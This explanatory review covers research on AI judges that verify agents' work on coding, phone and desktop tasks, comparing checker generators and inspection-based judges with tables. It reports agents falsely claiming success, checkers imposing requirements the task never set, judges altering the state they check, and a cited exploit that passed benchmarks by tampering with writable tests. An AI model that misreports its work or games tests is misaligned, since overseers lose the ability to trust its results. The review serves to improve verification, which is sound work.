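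The researchers compared the checkers' verdicts with the official ones using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the checker and the official tests each pass half of the solutions, pₑ is 0.5, and 86% agreement gives a kappa of 0.72. The researchers counted a missing verdict as wrong, so a harness that often fails to produce a working checker can score below zero.

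| Harness and model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest ordinary harness, GLM-5.2 | 0.396 | −0.043 | −0.201 |
| Strongest ordinary harness, GLM-5.2 | 0.693 | 0.387 | 0.474 |
| Veritas, GLM-5.2 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.548 |
| Veritas, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.692 | 0.277 | 0.423 |
| Veritas, Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.554 | 0.680 | 0.712 |
| Veritas, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.533 | 0.217 |

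The choice of harness mattered a lot, even with the same model. No model was best throughout, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last of the four on Terminal-Bench. Veritas's lead over the best ordinary harness is less certain, because it is only 0.03 to 0.08 on these benchmarks, and repeated runs of the same set-up on another benchmark differed by 0.04 to 0.08.

The SWE-bench figures also come from an easy test. For each task, the researchers tested checkers on the official patch, an empty patch and, where possible, the official patch with one line missing. The official patch was the only correct solution in the test, so the figures don't show whether a checker would accept a different valid fix.

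One TB-Science task shows what a good checker can add. The agent has to write a program that locates damage on a 40 cm square plate using ultrasonic signals recorded by sensors on the plate. The environment includes a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate.

On its own, OpenCode wrote a checker that only tested whether the answer was a valid point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas's checker altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points and required each answer to be within 3 cm of the corresponding point. The placeholder failed and the reference solution passed. The model could write this test without the answer to the original problem because it had chosen the damage points itself.

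### Checkers that reject good work

Generated checkers are usually too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the checkers from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, while rejecting 97% of the untouched environments and 89% of the damaged solutions.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this more thoroughly. Models again wrote checkers from the task and its environment, without access to the reference checker or the solutions used for scoring. Those solutions included valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the checker. Three of the researchers also worked on Veritas, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

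Of the benchmark's 222 tasks, 47 are from SWE-bench Verified, each with about four correct and nine wrong patches. The table gives results on these 47 for some of the 19 models, all using the same harness.

| Model writing the checker | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 93.2% | 83% |
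| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% | 75% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.0% | 81.4% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% | 47% |

On average across the 19 models, the checkers accepted 40.2% of the correct patches and rejected 90.6% of the wrong ones. Balanced accuracy can fall below 50% because a crash or missing verdict counts as an error. The differences between models are large, but each model wrote its checkers only once, so a small gap in the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

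Checkers that failed every solution to a task, correct or not, caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed across all task types. A developer can catch many of these checkers by running each one on a solution known to be correct. If no such solution is available, a checker that has never passed anything is worth inspecting before anyone trusts its verdicts.

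A checker that accepts one correct solution may still reject others. For a bug in Django, a web framework, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that rejected any patch editing a file named `__init__.py`. The task didn't prohibit such edits, and all four correct patches made them. The model had tested its checker on a fix to a different file, so the test passed and the unnecessary rule remained. For a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, two of the model's checkers rejected changes to a folder that contained the code needing repair.

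To expose these rules, the model needed to try a solution that differed in ways the task allowed, because more tests of the same kind would have missed them. A checker with looser rules can still reject wrong solutions. Three other checkers for the Django task accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones.

### When the reference tests are wrong

Tests written by people are sometimes over-specific or incomplete. An over-specific test checks for something the task never required, such as the exact wording of an error message, so it can reject valid patches. An incomplete test leaves some required behaviour unchecked, so it can accept incorrect patches.

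According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had the first fault, tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were more likely to have faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues note that outsiders have also audited and repaired SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks.

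The researchers found the second fault more often in the official checkers they audited themselves. One of the benchmarks was DeepSWE, which shares its name with the judges above. They removed one block of changes at a time from each correct patch, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete patch still received full marks.

The software that runs the tests can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program reading the results counted skipped tests as passes. An agent may also be able to tamper with the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify. A safer judge copies only the patch into a clean environment, and keeps the tests and the program that reports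 their results where the patch can't modify them.

Faulty tests also distort the measured accuracy of a judge. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the reference tests reject 6 of these and accept 4 of the 40 wrong ones. The labels then show 58 successes and 42 failures. A perfect judge agrees with 54 of the 58 success labels and 36 of the 42 failure labels, so its balanced accuracy appears to be 89%. A judge that learned to repeat the tests' mistakes would score 100%.

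That is a risk for scorers trained on test results. Shum and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing tasks that no agent had solved, since unfair tests often caused those failures. A developer can also ask people to review the patches on which the judge and the tests disagree. In this example there are ten such patches, all with wrong labels.

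## Letting the judge operate the live interface

Phone and desktop apps rarely come with tests for the result a user wanted, but a judge can inspect the app after the agent stops. Some judges only read the screen and the stored data, while others also click and type.

### From an instruction to a verdict

VeriCUA, the system by Sun and colleagues, takes the cautious approach. None of its commands clicks or types. Suppose a user asks for a new note called "Rent" with the text "due Friday". The judge works in six steps:

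1. It looks through up to three apps and six databases to find where the notes app keeps its notes.
2. It writes the requirements. A model drafts two lists, then merges them. Here the result is that a new note called "Rent" exists and that it contains "due Friday". Both are *hard* requirements, meaning that the run can't pass without them. The prompt rules out requirements about the agent's method, or about a storage folder the user never mentioned.
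3. It writes two checks for each hard requirement, using different sources where it can, such as the app's database and a file search. Each check combines a few reads with a test of what they return. The test is either a short expression that a program evaluates or a question for a separate model call.
4. It runs the checks and separates what it observed from what the agent claimed. A database row can support a requirement. The agent's closing message can suggest where to look, but can't show that a requirement is met.
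5. It gives each requirement a status. One confirmation from stored data makes it *met*. Two separate checks that contradict it make it *unmet*. Otherwise it is *unknown*.
6. It passes the run if every hard requirement is met, and fails it if any is unmet. In all other cases it abstains.

Step 5 requires two contradictions because a failed search is weak evidence, but a single misread row is enough to confirm a requirement.

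### Results on phones and desktops

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, which covers scientific desktop software. Each benchmark's own checker supplied the reference labels. They compared VeriCUA with two other judges. The first saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and answered in one word. The second wrote a checking script for each task and ran it once with full access to the machine, but without the transcript or any record of the initial state.

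The balanced accuracy figures for OSWorld and ScienceBoard are calculated from the published results.

| Benchmark | Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot | 78.4% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated checker | 82.4% | 82.7% | 77.8% | 84.8% | 16.9% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.6% | 87.9% | 7.7% |
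| OSWorld | Screenshot | 73.4% | 73.6% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| OSWorld | Generated checker | 75.9% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.1% | 25.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot | 71.6% | 67.6% | 42.9% | 60.0% | 24.8% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated checker | 76.9% | 75.4% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 86.4% | 77.3% | 77.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% |

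The AndroidWorld false acceptance rates don't quite match the other columns, which imply 6, 8 and 3 false acceptances among 41 failed runs, or rates of 14.6%, 19.5% and 7.3%. VeriCUA is still the strictest of the three judges on every benchmark, and it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success, more than either of the others.

The screenshot judge is a weak baseline because it sees so little of the run. In separate tests on recorded runs, a judge that compared a list of key points with up to six screenshots reached 83.4% accuracy on OSWorld and 91.2% on AndroidWorld. VeriCUA, limited to the same recordings, reached 86.3% and 94.3%. These scores can't be compared directly with the table, which covers different runs, but they suggest that a better transcript reader would have narrowed the gap.

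Label errors also affect the OSWorld result. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances there to the official checker, which had marked successful runs as failures. Correcting those labels would raise VeriCUA's precision from 80% to about 93%. The other judges may have passed some of the same runs, so their scores could rise too.

### How abstentions affect the scores

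VeriCUA decided 82% of the runs on AndroidWorld, 78% on OSWorld and 70% on ScienceBoard. The table above counts every abstention as a fail. If d is the share of runs the judge decided, a is its accuracy on those runs, and f is the share of undecided runs that had really failed, then

accuracy = d × a + (1 − d) × f

On AndroidWorld this is 0.824 × 0.951 + 0.176 × 0.692 = 0.905. An undecided run counts as a correct judgment whenever the agent had failed, even though the judge never concluded that it had. The published percentages imply the following counts, which could be off by one for OSWorld.

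| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 74 | 361 | 169 |
| Decided correctly | 58 | 250 | 109 |
| Wrongly passed | 3 | 28 | 7 |
| Wrongly failed | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Undecided, agent had failed | 9 | 37 | 37 |
| Undecided, agent had succeeded | 4 | 42 | 13 |

This matters most on ScienceBoard, where the agent failed 76.3% of the tasks. A judge that marked every run as a failure would be 76.3% accurate, better than the screenshot judge and almost level with the generated checker. VeriCUA leads the generated checker by 9.5 points in accuracy but by only about 2 in balanced accuracy. On OSWorld, its lead falls from 3.6 points in accuracy to about 2.5 in balanced accuracy.

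On the runs VeriCUA decided, its accuracy is 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6%, but comparing these figures with the other judges' accuracy also favors VeriCUA, because the other judges had to answer the difficult runs as well. Precision and recall are more useful for collecting training examples. A developer who kept only the OSWorld runs that VeriCUA passed would have 142 examples, 28 of them failures according to the official labels, and would lose 46 of the 160 successes, nearly all because VeriCUA abstained.

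### Stored data and the visible screen

On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA with interface inspection alone. It reached a verdict on 45% of the runs, compared with 82% when it could also read stored data. The added access raised recall from 57.6% to 87.9%, while false acceptances stayed at three. Every additional correct verdict relied on a file or an app's stored data. With interface inspection alone, accuracy was 77.0%, slightly below that of the one-word screenshot judge, because so many abstentions counted as fails.

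A judge that can't click sees only what the agent left on the screen. If the agent finished on the home screen, a fresh screenshot won't show the note. The test therefore shows how useful stored data is to a judge that can't navigate, but not how well navigation could replace that data.

Some requirements depend on appearance, but VeriCUA's default checks use stored data and text descriptions of the screen, without images. The researchers combined three default passes with a fourth that could view screenshots and image files, and tested this on phone runs selected partly because earlier passes had abstained or disagreed. The combined judge gave a verdict if all the passes that reached one agreed, and abstained if they conflicted. Adding the visual pass raised both the share of runs decided and agreement with the labels to 87%, and it helped even when the total number of passes stayed the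 same.

### Sending an agent to look

*PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge move around the interface by dividing the work between two models. A general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acts as the *reasoner* and turns the user's instruction into a short probing task. V-Droid, an 8-billion-parameter model built to operate phones, then carries out that task on the live device.

In one run, the user wanted to move a note called shy_king_copy.md from one folder to another. A transcript-reading judge saw a file with a similar name on the crowded last screen and wrongly marked the run as a failure. ProRe's reasoner asked V-Droid to look for the note in the destination folder, which took five steps, while the agent's run had taken eleven. V-Droid then summarised the agent's transcript and its own findings as two lists of short claims. The reasoner discarded irrelevant claims, checked whether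 the rest confirmed or contradicted each other, and decided whether the run had succeeded.

Probing is usually easier than doing the original task. On AndroidWorld, V-Droid completed 66.7% of the probing tasks and 53.6% of the original ones, and the probes took fewer than half as many steps. On AndroidLab, another phone benchmark, the figures were 65.9% and 27.5%. But about a third of the probes failed, so the reasoner has to avoid concluding from a failed probe that the original run failed.

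The results from adding ProRe's parts one at a time show how easily that mistake happens. The errors are percentages of all runs.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failures passed | Successes failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probing | 88.8% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Probing with a standard question | 89.5% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Reasoner writes the probing task | 91.4% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Reasoner also compares claims | 93.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
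| Repeated, revised probes | 94.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Simple probing removed two thirds of the false acceptances but more than doubled the false rejections, so accuracy hardly changed. Better questions and a careful comparison of the claims then recovered most of the good runs. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so each of the last three improvements amounts to two to four runs.

Across three agents on AndroidWorld, ProRe averaged 93.7% accuracy without repeated probes, compared with 88.4% for the best of four transcript-reading methods. The gap in F1 was wider, at 83.0% versus 63.6%, largely because one agent succeeded in only 7.9% of its runs and the transcript-reading methods recognised few of those successes. A judge that failed all of that agent's runs would still have been about 92% accurate.

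A small model, V-Droid, was good enough to do the probing. Accuracy was 93.1% with V-Droid, 90.5% with a phone agent running on GPT-5, and 85.7% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reasoner's ability mattered more. With GPT-4o as the reasoner, accuracy fell to 85.0%, below the 88.8% that ProRe reached without any probing.

### Starting from the transcript

A judge that probes every run does unnecessary work when the transcript already settles the question. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built VAGEN to try the simplest evidence first. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in three stages:

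1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and the final screenshot. If they clearly show success or failure, it stops.
2. It opens earlier screenshots that look relevant, and stops as soon as it has enough evidence.
3. It investigates the live machine with shell commands, Python code or the mouse and keyboard.

One OSWorld task was to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The agent opened the notification panel and tried to click the switch, but the panel closed. The agent then claimed success. VAGEN looked at the screenshots from before and after and couldn't tell whether the click had worked. It then took a new screenshot, noticed a notification on the desktop, and looked for the switch. It opened the wrong menu, pressed Escape and tried again. The switch was off, and shell commands confirmed it.

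The researchers compared VAGEN with other judges that ran on the same model. That model was as capable as one of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger than the other, UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| Judge | Main evidence | OSWorld accuracy, Claude's runs | OSWorld accuracy, UI-TARS's runs | AndroidWorld accuracy, Claude's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
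| ZeroGUI | Many screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| FullTrajEval | The same, with the agent's actions and text | 84.7% | 85.3% | 87.9% |
| ProRe | Probing and transcript claims | 87.3% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| VAGEN | Transcript, then interaction if needed | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.1% |

On OSWorld, the two screenshot readers saw only the last 15 screenshots, so VAGEN also had access to more of the transcript.

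The OSWorld columns use human-corrected labels. Two researchers reviewed the runs that the official checker had failed, and agreed that 34 of Claude's had succeeded. In one, the agent had to name a photo after a mountain and called it "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the checker's list of accepted names. VAGEN's accuracy on Claude's runs was only 83.1% against the original labels and 9.8 points higher against the corrected ones, so it must have passed nearly all of the runs whose labels changed. Cui and colleagues don't report whether the reviewers had already seen the judges' verdicts, which might have influenced them.

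Removing VAGEN's tools shows which kind of access helped. These accuracy figures use the original OSWorld labels.

| Tools available | Claude's runs | UI-TARS's runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| No access to earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| No shell or Python | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| No mouse or keyboard | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| No interaction with the machine | 78.5% | 79.2% |

In VAGEN, the mouse and keyboard supplied most of the gain from interaction, while shell and Python added little. VeriCUA's results seem to favor reading stored data, but VeriCUA had no way to navigate the interface. A judge that can click can open the saved document or the settings page and see the same information it would get from reading a file. VeriCUA also studies the phone's databases before writing its checks, which may make its reads more productive than VAGEN's improvised commands. A builder who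 can give the judge only one kind of access has reason to choose stored data for an instrumented phone, and the mouse and keyboard for a desktop with many unfamiliar programs.

One weakness of VAGEN is that it decides whether to inspect the machine based on the transcript, the evidence most likely to mislead it. If the final screenshot shows the new date in the unsaved letter and the log shows a save command, the judge may stop at the first stage without inspecting the machine. The summary it reads leaves out the agent's plans but keeps the agent's descriptions of the screen, which can also contain false claims. When a requirement is that a file or setting has changed, it would be safer to require the judge to inspect the machine.

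The researchers also used the judges to train UI-TARS on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with rewards from VAGEN, and to 30.5% with rewards from ProRe.

### Checking each claim before using it

A judge can find the right evidence and still report it wrongly. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) designed SAURON, the judge in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, to catch such errors. SAURON queries stored data and the transcript of an agent working in a simulated personal-data environment. It doesn't operate a live interface, but its method would work equally well on evidence from a probe.

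One model investigates and submits claims, each with the exact location of its source. The software fetches each cited source again. It compares exact values mechanically, and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage. If a claim fails, it goes back to the investigator with a reason. A further step accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it. In one example, a user asks for an update to a savings report. The investigator claims that the saved report lists the month's Amazon spending as $1,147, and that the account data the agent retrieved lists it as $1,832.48. The two totals differ, so the requirement that they match is unmet.

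The main test used 2,586 human-labeled requirements from 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, SAURON had an F1 of 0.96 for detecting unmet requirements, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, an inspecting judge without access to the transcript. SAURON also had the highest F1 with each of the seven other models tested. It disagreed with the human labels on 65 requirements, and all but three of those disagreements were over how to read the requirement.

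On a smaller set, removing SAURON's access to the transcript lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the claim checks lowered it by only 0.03. Most of the benefit therefore came from having both sources, and the judge was already strong without the checks.

In a second experiment, the researchers designed faults, planted them in 637 runs and paired each run with a clean version. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs, for a score of 0.95 (the difference between the two rates). A version of Gandalf that received the full transcript as well as its usual access to the final state scored 0.67. On actions that appeared to succeed but changed nothing, like the save command in the letter example, SAURON scored 1.00. This version of Gandalf scored −0.10 on them, even though it had evidence of both the apparent success and the unchanged state. Because the faults were artificial,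 the scores may not carry over to the errors agents make in ordinary use.

If SAURON runs out of budget before deciding whether a requirement is met, it marks the requirement as unmet, whereas VeriCUA leaves it as unknown. SAURON's approach gives every run a verdict, but the score then doesn't distinguish a proven failure from an unfinished investigation.

### When the judge changes what it is checking

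A judge that can click may finish the agent's work by accident. In the letter example, clicking "Save" to get past the dialog box would write the new date to disk. A judge that then opened the file would find the right date and pass a failed run. In the Do Not Disturb case, one click on the switch would have completed the task.

ProRe deals with this mainly through its prompts, which instruct the probing agent never to report its own actions as the original agent's work, and the reasoner to discard claims about accidental saves or edits. But discarding a claim doesn't restore an overwritten file, and the reasoner can only discount changes it knows about. The prompt for writing probing tasks also includes two risky style examples, one to change a calendar setting and one to mark a book as read. If the user had asked the agent to mark that book as read, a probe worded like the second example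 would complete the task itself.

VAGEN offers indirect evidence that the problem is small. Cui and colleagues ran the judge several times on the same machine without resetting it, and took a majority vote. In one version, a prompt and a second model barred the judge from changing files or settings. Accuracy was only slightly lower without that restriction. They conclude that judges mostly read and rarely alter important evidence, but they still recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions. They didn't count the runs in which the judge changed something, so a small average effect could hide a few serious errors.

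ProRe can also send several probes at once, each to its own phone emulator. It replays the agent's actions on each emulator and matches buttons approximately if the screen differs. Using separate emulators prevents the probes from disturbing one another, but the replay may be inexact.

Checking in the right order gives some protection on its own. The judge should read the files, databases and settings first, then take a fresh screenshot, and click only if a requirement is still unresolved. It should keep the early readings so that a later click can't replace the original evidence. If it clicks something that might save or send data or change a setting, and there is no snapshot to restore, it should rely only on what it read before that click.

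## Whether a weaker judge can use the tools it is given

A judge with safe access to everything the agent left behind can still reach the wrong verdict. It has to choose a check that is relevant to the requirement, read the result correctly, and stop once it has enough evidence. A weaker model can fail at any of these steps and still appear to have inspected the work thoroughly.

Getting a model to check work is easier than getting it to catch the errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. The agents attempted a check after 99.5% of their complete solutions, and when a check reported an error, the error was real about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions still passed the checks.

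### Where inspections go wrong

Shi and colleagues sorted the errors of their DeepSeek judge in *AJ-Bench* into four types.

| Category | Skipped a needed check | Used the wrong tool | Misread the output | Reasoned badly from correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 12% | Negligible | 57% | 31% |
| Deep search | 4% | 2% | 40% | 54% |
| Files | 5% | 2% | 56% | 37% |
| PostgreSQL | 6% | 3% | 49% | 42% |
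| PowerPoint | 22% | Negligible | 67% | 11% |
| Word | Negligible | Negligible | 67% | 33% |
| Excel | 20% | Negligible | 60% | 20% |

The desktop rows are based on very few errors (the PowerPoint percentages could come from just nine). The judge almost never picked the wrong tool, but the wrong-tool column doesn't count cases where it used the right tool to look in the wrong place.

For example, in one file task the agent had to find and fix a bug in VoteNet, a program that detects objects in 3D scans. One layer of its neural network receives two sets of 256 features, 512 in all, but the code declared an input size of 256. The agent missed this and added an unrelated line that stores some index numbers.

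The judge opened the right file and read all several hundred lines. It traced the flow of data through the layers and analysed the index numbers at length, because the agent's edit had drawn its attention to them. But it never compared the faulty layer's declared size with the size of its input. The judge evidently passed the fix, since the fix was wrong and Shi and colleagues list the case among the judge's errors.

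The judge had checked whether the new line fitted the rest of the program, which it could do even if the bug remained. Its long analysis made the verdict look well supported but didn't test whether the bug was fixed. A judge able to run code could have fed the network a small input, which would probably have caused an error at the faulty layer. Shi and colleagues count this case as misread output, but the main mistake was the choice of check, so their table may understate how often judges check the wrong thing.

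Much stronger models can make the same mistake. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents abstain when they should, none of eleven models questioned physically impossible evidence. Some ran a verification tool that compared only the times, accepted its positive result and reported full confidence.

Better access would not have prevented two other errors in *AJ-Bench*. In one task, the agent was supposed to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder but left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven duplicate pairs and considered the strict reading of the instruction, then accepted the agent's looser one. In another task, the judge correctly concluded that a required file did not exist, but the software recorded a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of output budget or that the software read an earlier answer. A developer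 can catch the second error by comparing each recorded verdict with the judge's written conclusion.

### Tool output that omits its limits

Suppose a judge searches a mail log to confirm that the agent sent nothing. The tool is designed to search only the latest 100 entries, and it prints "no matches". The judge has no way to know that the tool skipped the older entries.

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found faults in the tools of a research assistant used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The tools ran correctly, but their printed output left out search limits, caps on the number of results, or the type of identifier. In one test, the models checking the answers accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90. After Jeffries added the missing details to the output, the models rejected all 90.

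The remedy is for every tool to print where it searched and whether it left anything out.

### The AgentHorizon recordings

Lù and colleagues designed *AgentHorizon* to test whether judges can find the deciding evidence in a long recording. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions that differed in a requirement affecting success, then recorded themselves carrying out both instructions. A recording is a candidate success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other one.

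The 425 pairs gave 850 candidates of each kind. Reviewers kept all the failures but removed 327 of the successes because of doubts they couldn't resolve. That left 523 successes and 850 failures, or 1,373 items. The recordings last 166 hours and cover 112 applications on Windows, macOS and Linux.

In one failure, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangular accent, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. The recolouring and export then go as requested, so the work looks finished. A judge can't detect such failures by looking for crashes or abandoned work. When Qwen 3.6 27B judged the recordings without any instruction, it called about 99% of them successful, whether or not the instructions had been swapped. Because the failures come from swapped instructions, the scores don't measure how well judges detect ordinary agent failures, such as getting stuck in a loop.

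The direct judges received every action in one request, with a screenshot of each step reduced to 512 × 332 pixels. For some models, the researchers also merged each group of four screenshots into one image. The judges with record tools had none of the recording in their prompt. They had to open a text file listing the actions and could then open individual screenshots. The researchers asked them, in the prompt, to look at one or more screenshots.

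To find the hard items, Lù and colleagues had three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) judge each item eight times with tools. They classed an item as hard if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were correct. After setting aside 162 items for developing prompts, they had 528 hard items and 683 simpler ones.

### What the record tools changed

The table shows the eight models that judged both directly and with tools. Figures are percentages, given in that order.

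| Model | Balanced accuracy, hard items | Successes passed, hard items | Failures rejected, hard items | Balanced accuracy, simpler items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 → 80.9 | 56.4 → 71.8 | 80.7 → 90.0 | 84.4 → 92.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 → 77.7 | 70.0 → 65.6 | 84.7 → 89.7 | 88.4 → 86.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 → 69.2 | 85.9 → 67.4 | 47.2 → 71.1 | 94.0 → 91.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 → 70.4 | 93.8 → 75.3 | 61.5 → 65.4 | 96.0 → 93.6 |
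| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 → 64.6 | 95.2 → 77.1 | 43.9 → 52.2 | 92.7 → 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6 → 52.1 | 64.8 → 58.6 | 42.5 → 45.5 | 75.3 → 75.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 → 46.8 | 63.0 → 61.7 | 57.1 → 31.9 | 86.6 → 87.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5 → 49.4 | 44.5 → 70.5 | 48.5 → 28.2 | 72.6 → 69.9 |

With tools, only GPT-5.5 improved at recognising both successes and failures. Both Gemini models, both Qwen models and GPT-5.4 mini became stricter, rejecting more failures but also more successes. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of catching failures rose by 24 points, but its rate of passing successes fell by 18.5. Its net gain of 2.7 points could be due to chance in a set of 528 items.

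The weaker judges also opened less of the recording. Across the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 averaged 18.6 tool calls and 11.9 screenshots per item, Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 8.1 calls and 6.0 screenshots, and Gemma 4 31B averaged 2.3 calls and 1.0 screenshot. The Gemma judge did the minimum the prompt asked for, whereas it had received an image of every step when it was a direct judge.

Looking at more screenshots isn't enough either. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 8.3 screenshots on average, more than Qwen, but its balanced accuracy on the hard items was only 52.2%.

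The selection of hard items probably exaggerates the harm from tools, because open-weight models often got these items wrong while using tools. That puts tool-using judges that make similar mistakes at a disadvantage. The selection of simpler items favors such judges, and Gemma 4 31B, which loses 13 points with tools on the hard items, gains 1 on the simpler ones. Qwen 3.6 27B loses on both sets, by 7.2 and 2.4 points, so selection can't fully explain its result. Lù and colleagues also defined the hard set with each of the three models separately, and the ranking of judges barely changed. But all three versions used open-weight judges with tools, so they share the same bias.

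Image handling may matter too, because judges with tools opened screenshots one at a time, while the Qwen models' direct versions saw them merged in groups of four. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of choosing what to open from the other differences between the two ways of judging. It also doesn't test inspection of the final state, because the tools open only the recording. A judge that can't find a step in a long recording might still read a saved file correctly.

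### Changing the harness

The harness had a large effect on some models. Lù and colleagues ran three models in several harnesses with the same prompt and recordings. The table gives balanced accuracy on the hard items.

| Model | Codex | OpenCode | OpenHands | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 77.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 71.6% | 70.4% | 51.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 47.8% | 51.3% | 46.1% | 52.1% |

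Qwen was close to guessing in OpenHands and about 20 points better in Codex. GPT-5.5's gain over direct judging was 12.3 points in Codex but 8.6 in OpenCode. A developer should try at least two harnesses before deciding that a model can't use tools. Qwen, though, scored lower in every harness than the 77.6% it reached by reading everything at once.

### Side effects and missing inputs

*AgentHorizon* also asks judges to name the type of failure. For unwanted side effects, GPT-5.5 had the highest recall of the ten judges with tools, at only 24.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 was next at 12.1%, and Qwen 3.6 27B reached 5.6%.

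In these figures, a judge gets credit only if it both rejects the run and names the right type of failure. The 301 hard failures included 107 side effects, and GPT-5.5 wrongly passed about 30 of the 301. Even if all 30 were side effects, it rejected about 77 of the 107, or 72%. Much of its low score therefore comes from correctly rejecting runs but naming the wrong type. Weaker judges passed too many failures for the same calculation to be very informative about them.

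Some runs with side effects did pass. In one recording, the person completed the requested project update but posted it to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, apparently because the requested result existed, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

Lù and colleagues also removed parts of the input on 524 items, apparently with Qwen 3.6 27B as the judge. Balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing, when the judge had the instruction and only the final screenshot, and 57.7% when it had the instruction and the action log but no screenshots. They don't report a result with the complete input on the same items, so we don't know exactly how much the screenshots help. But a judge given only the final screenshot is unsuitable for recordings like these.

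### Training a judge to probe

A model that inspects badly when prompted may do better after training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Proactive Verification*, the other paper on a system called VeriCUA, in which a judge sends checks to a separate probe. They trained only the judge, which writes three to five checks and can send the unresolved ones to the probe at most twice. The probe can take up to 15 steps each time.

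The training had two stages. The judge first learned to imitate about 1,270 inspections by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, that had ended in correct verdicts. It then practised on new runs from OSWorld and received these rewards:

| Final verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The rewards teach the judge when to stop. Suppose it would be right with probability p from the recording alone, and with probability q after probing. Leaving aside undecided verdicts, the expected rewards are

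- without probing: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7
- with probing: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

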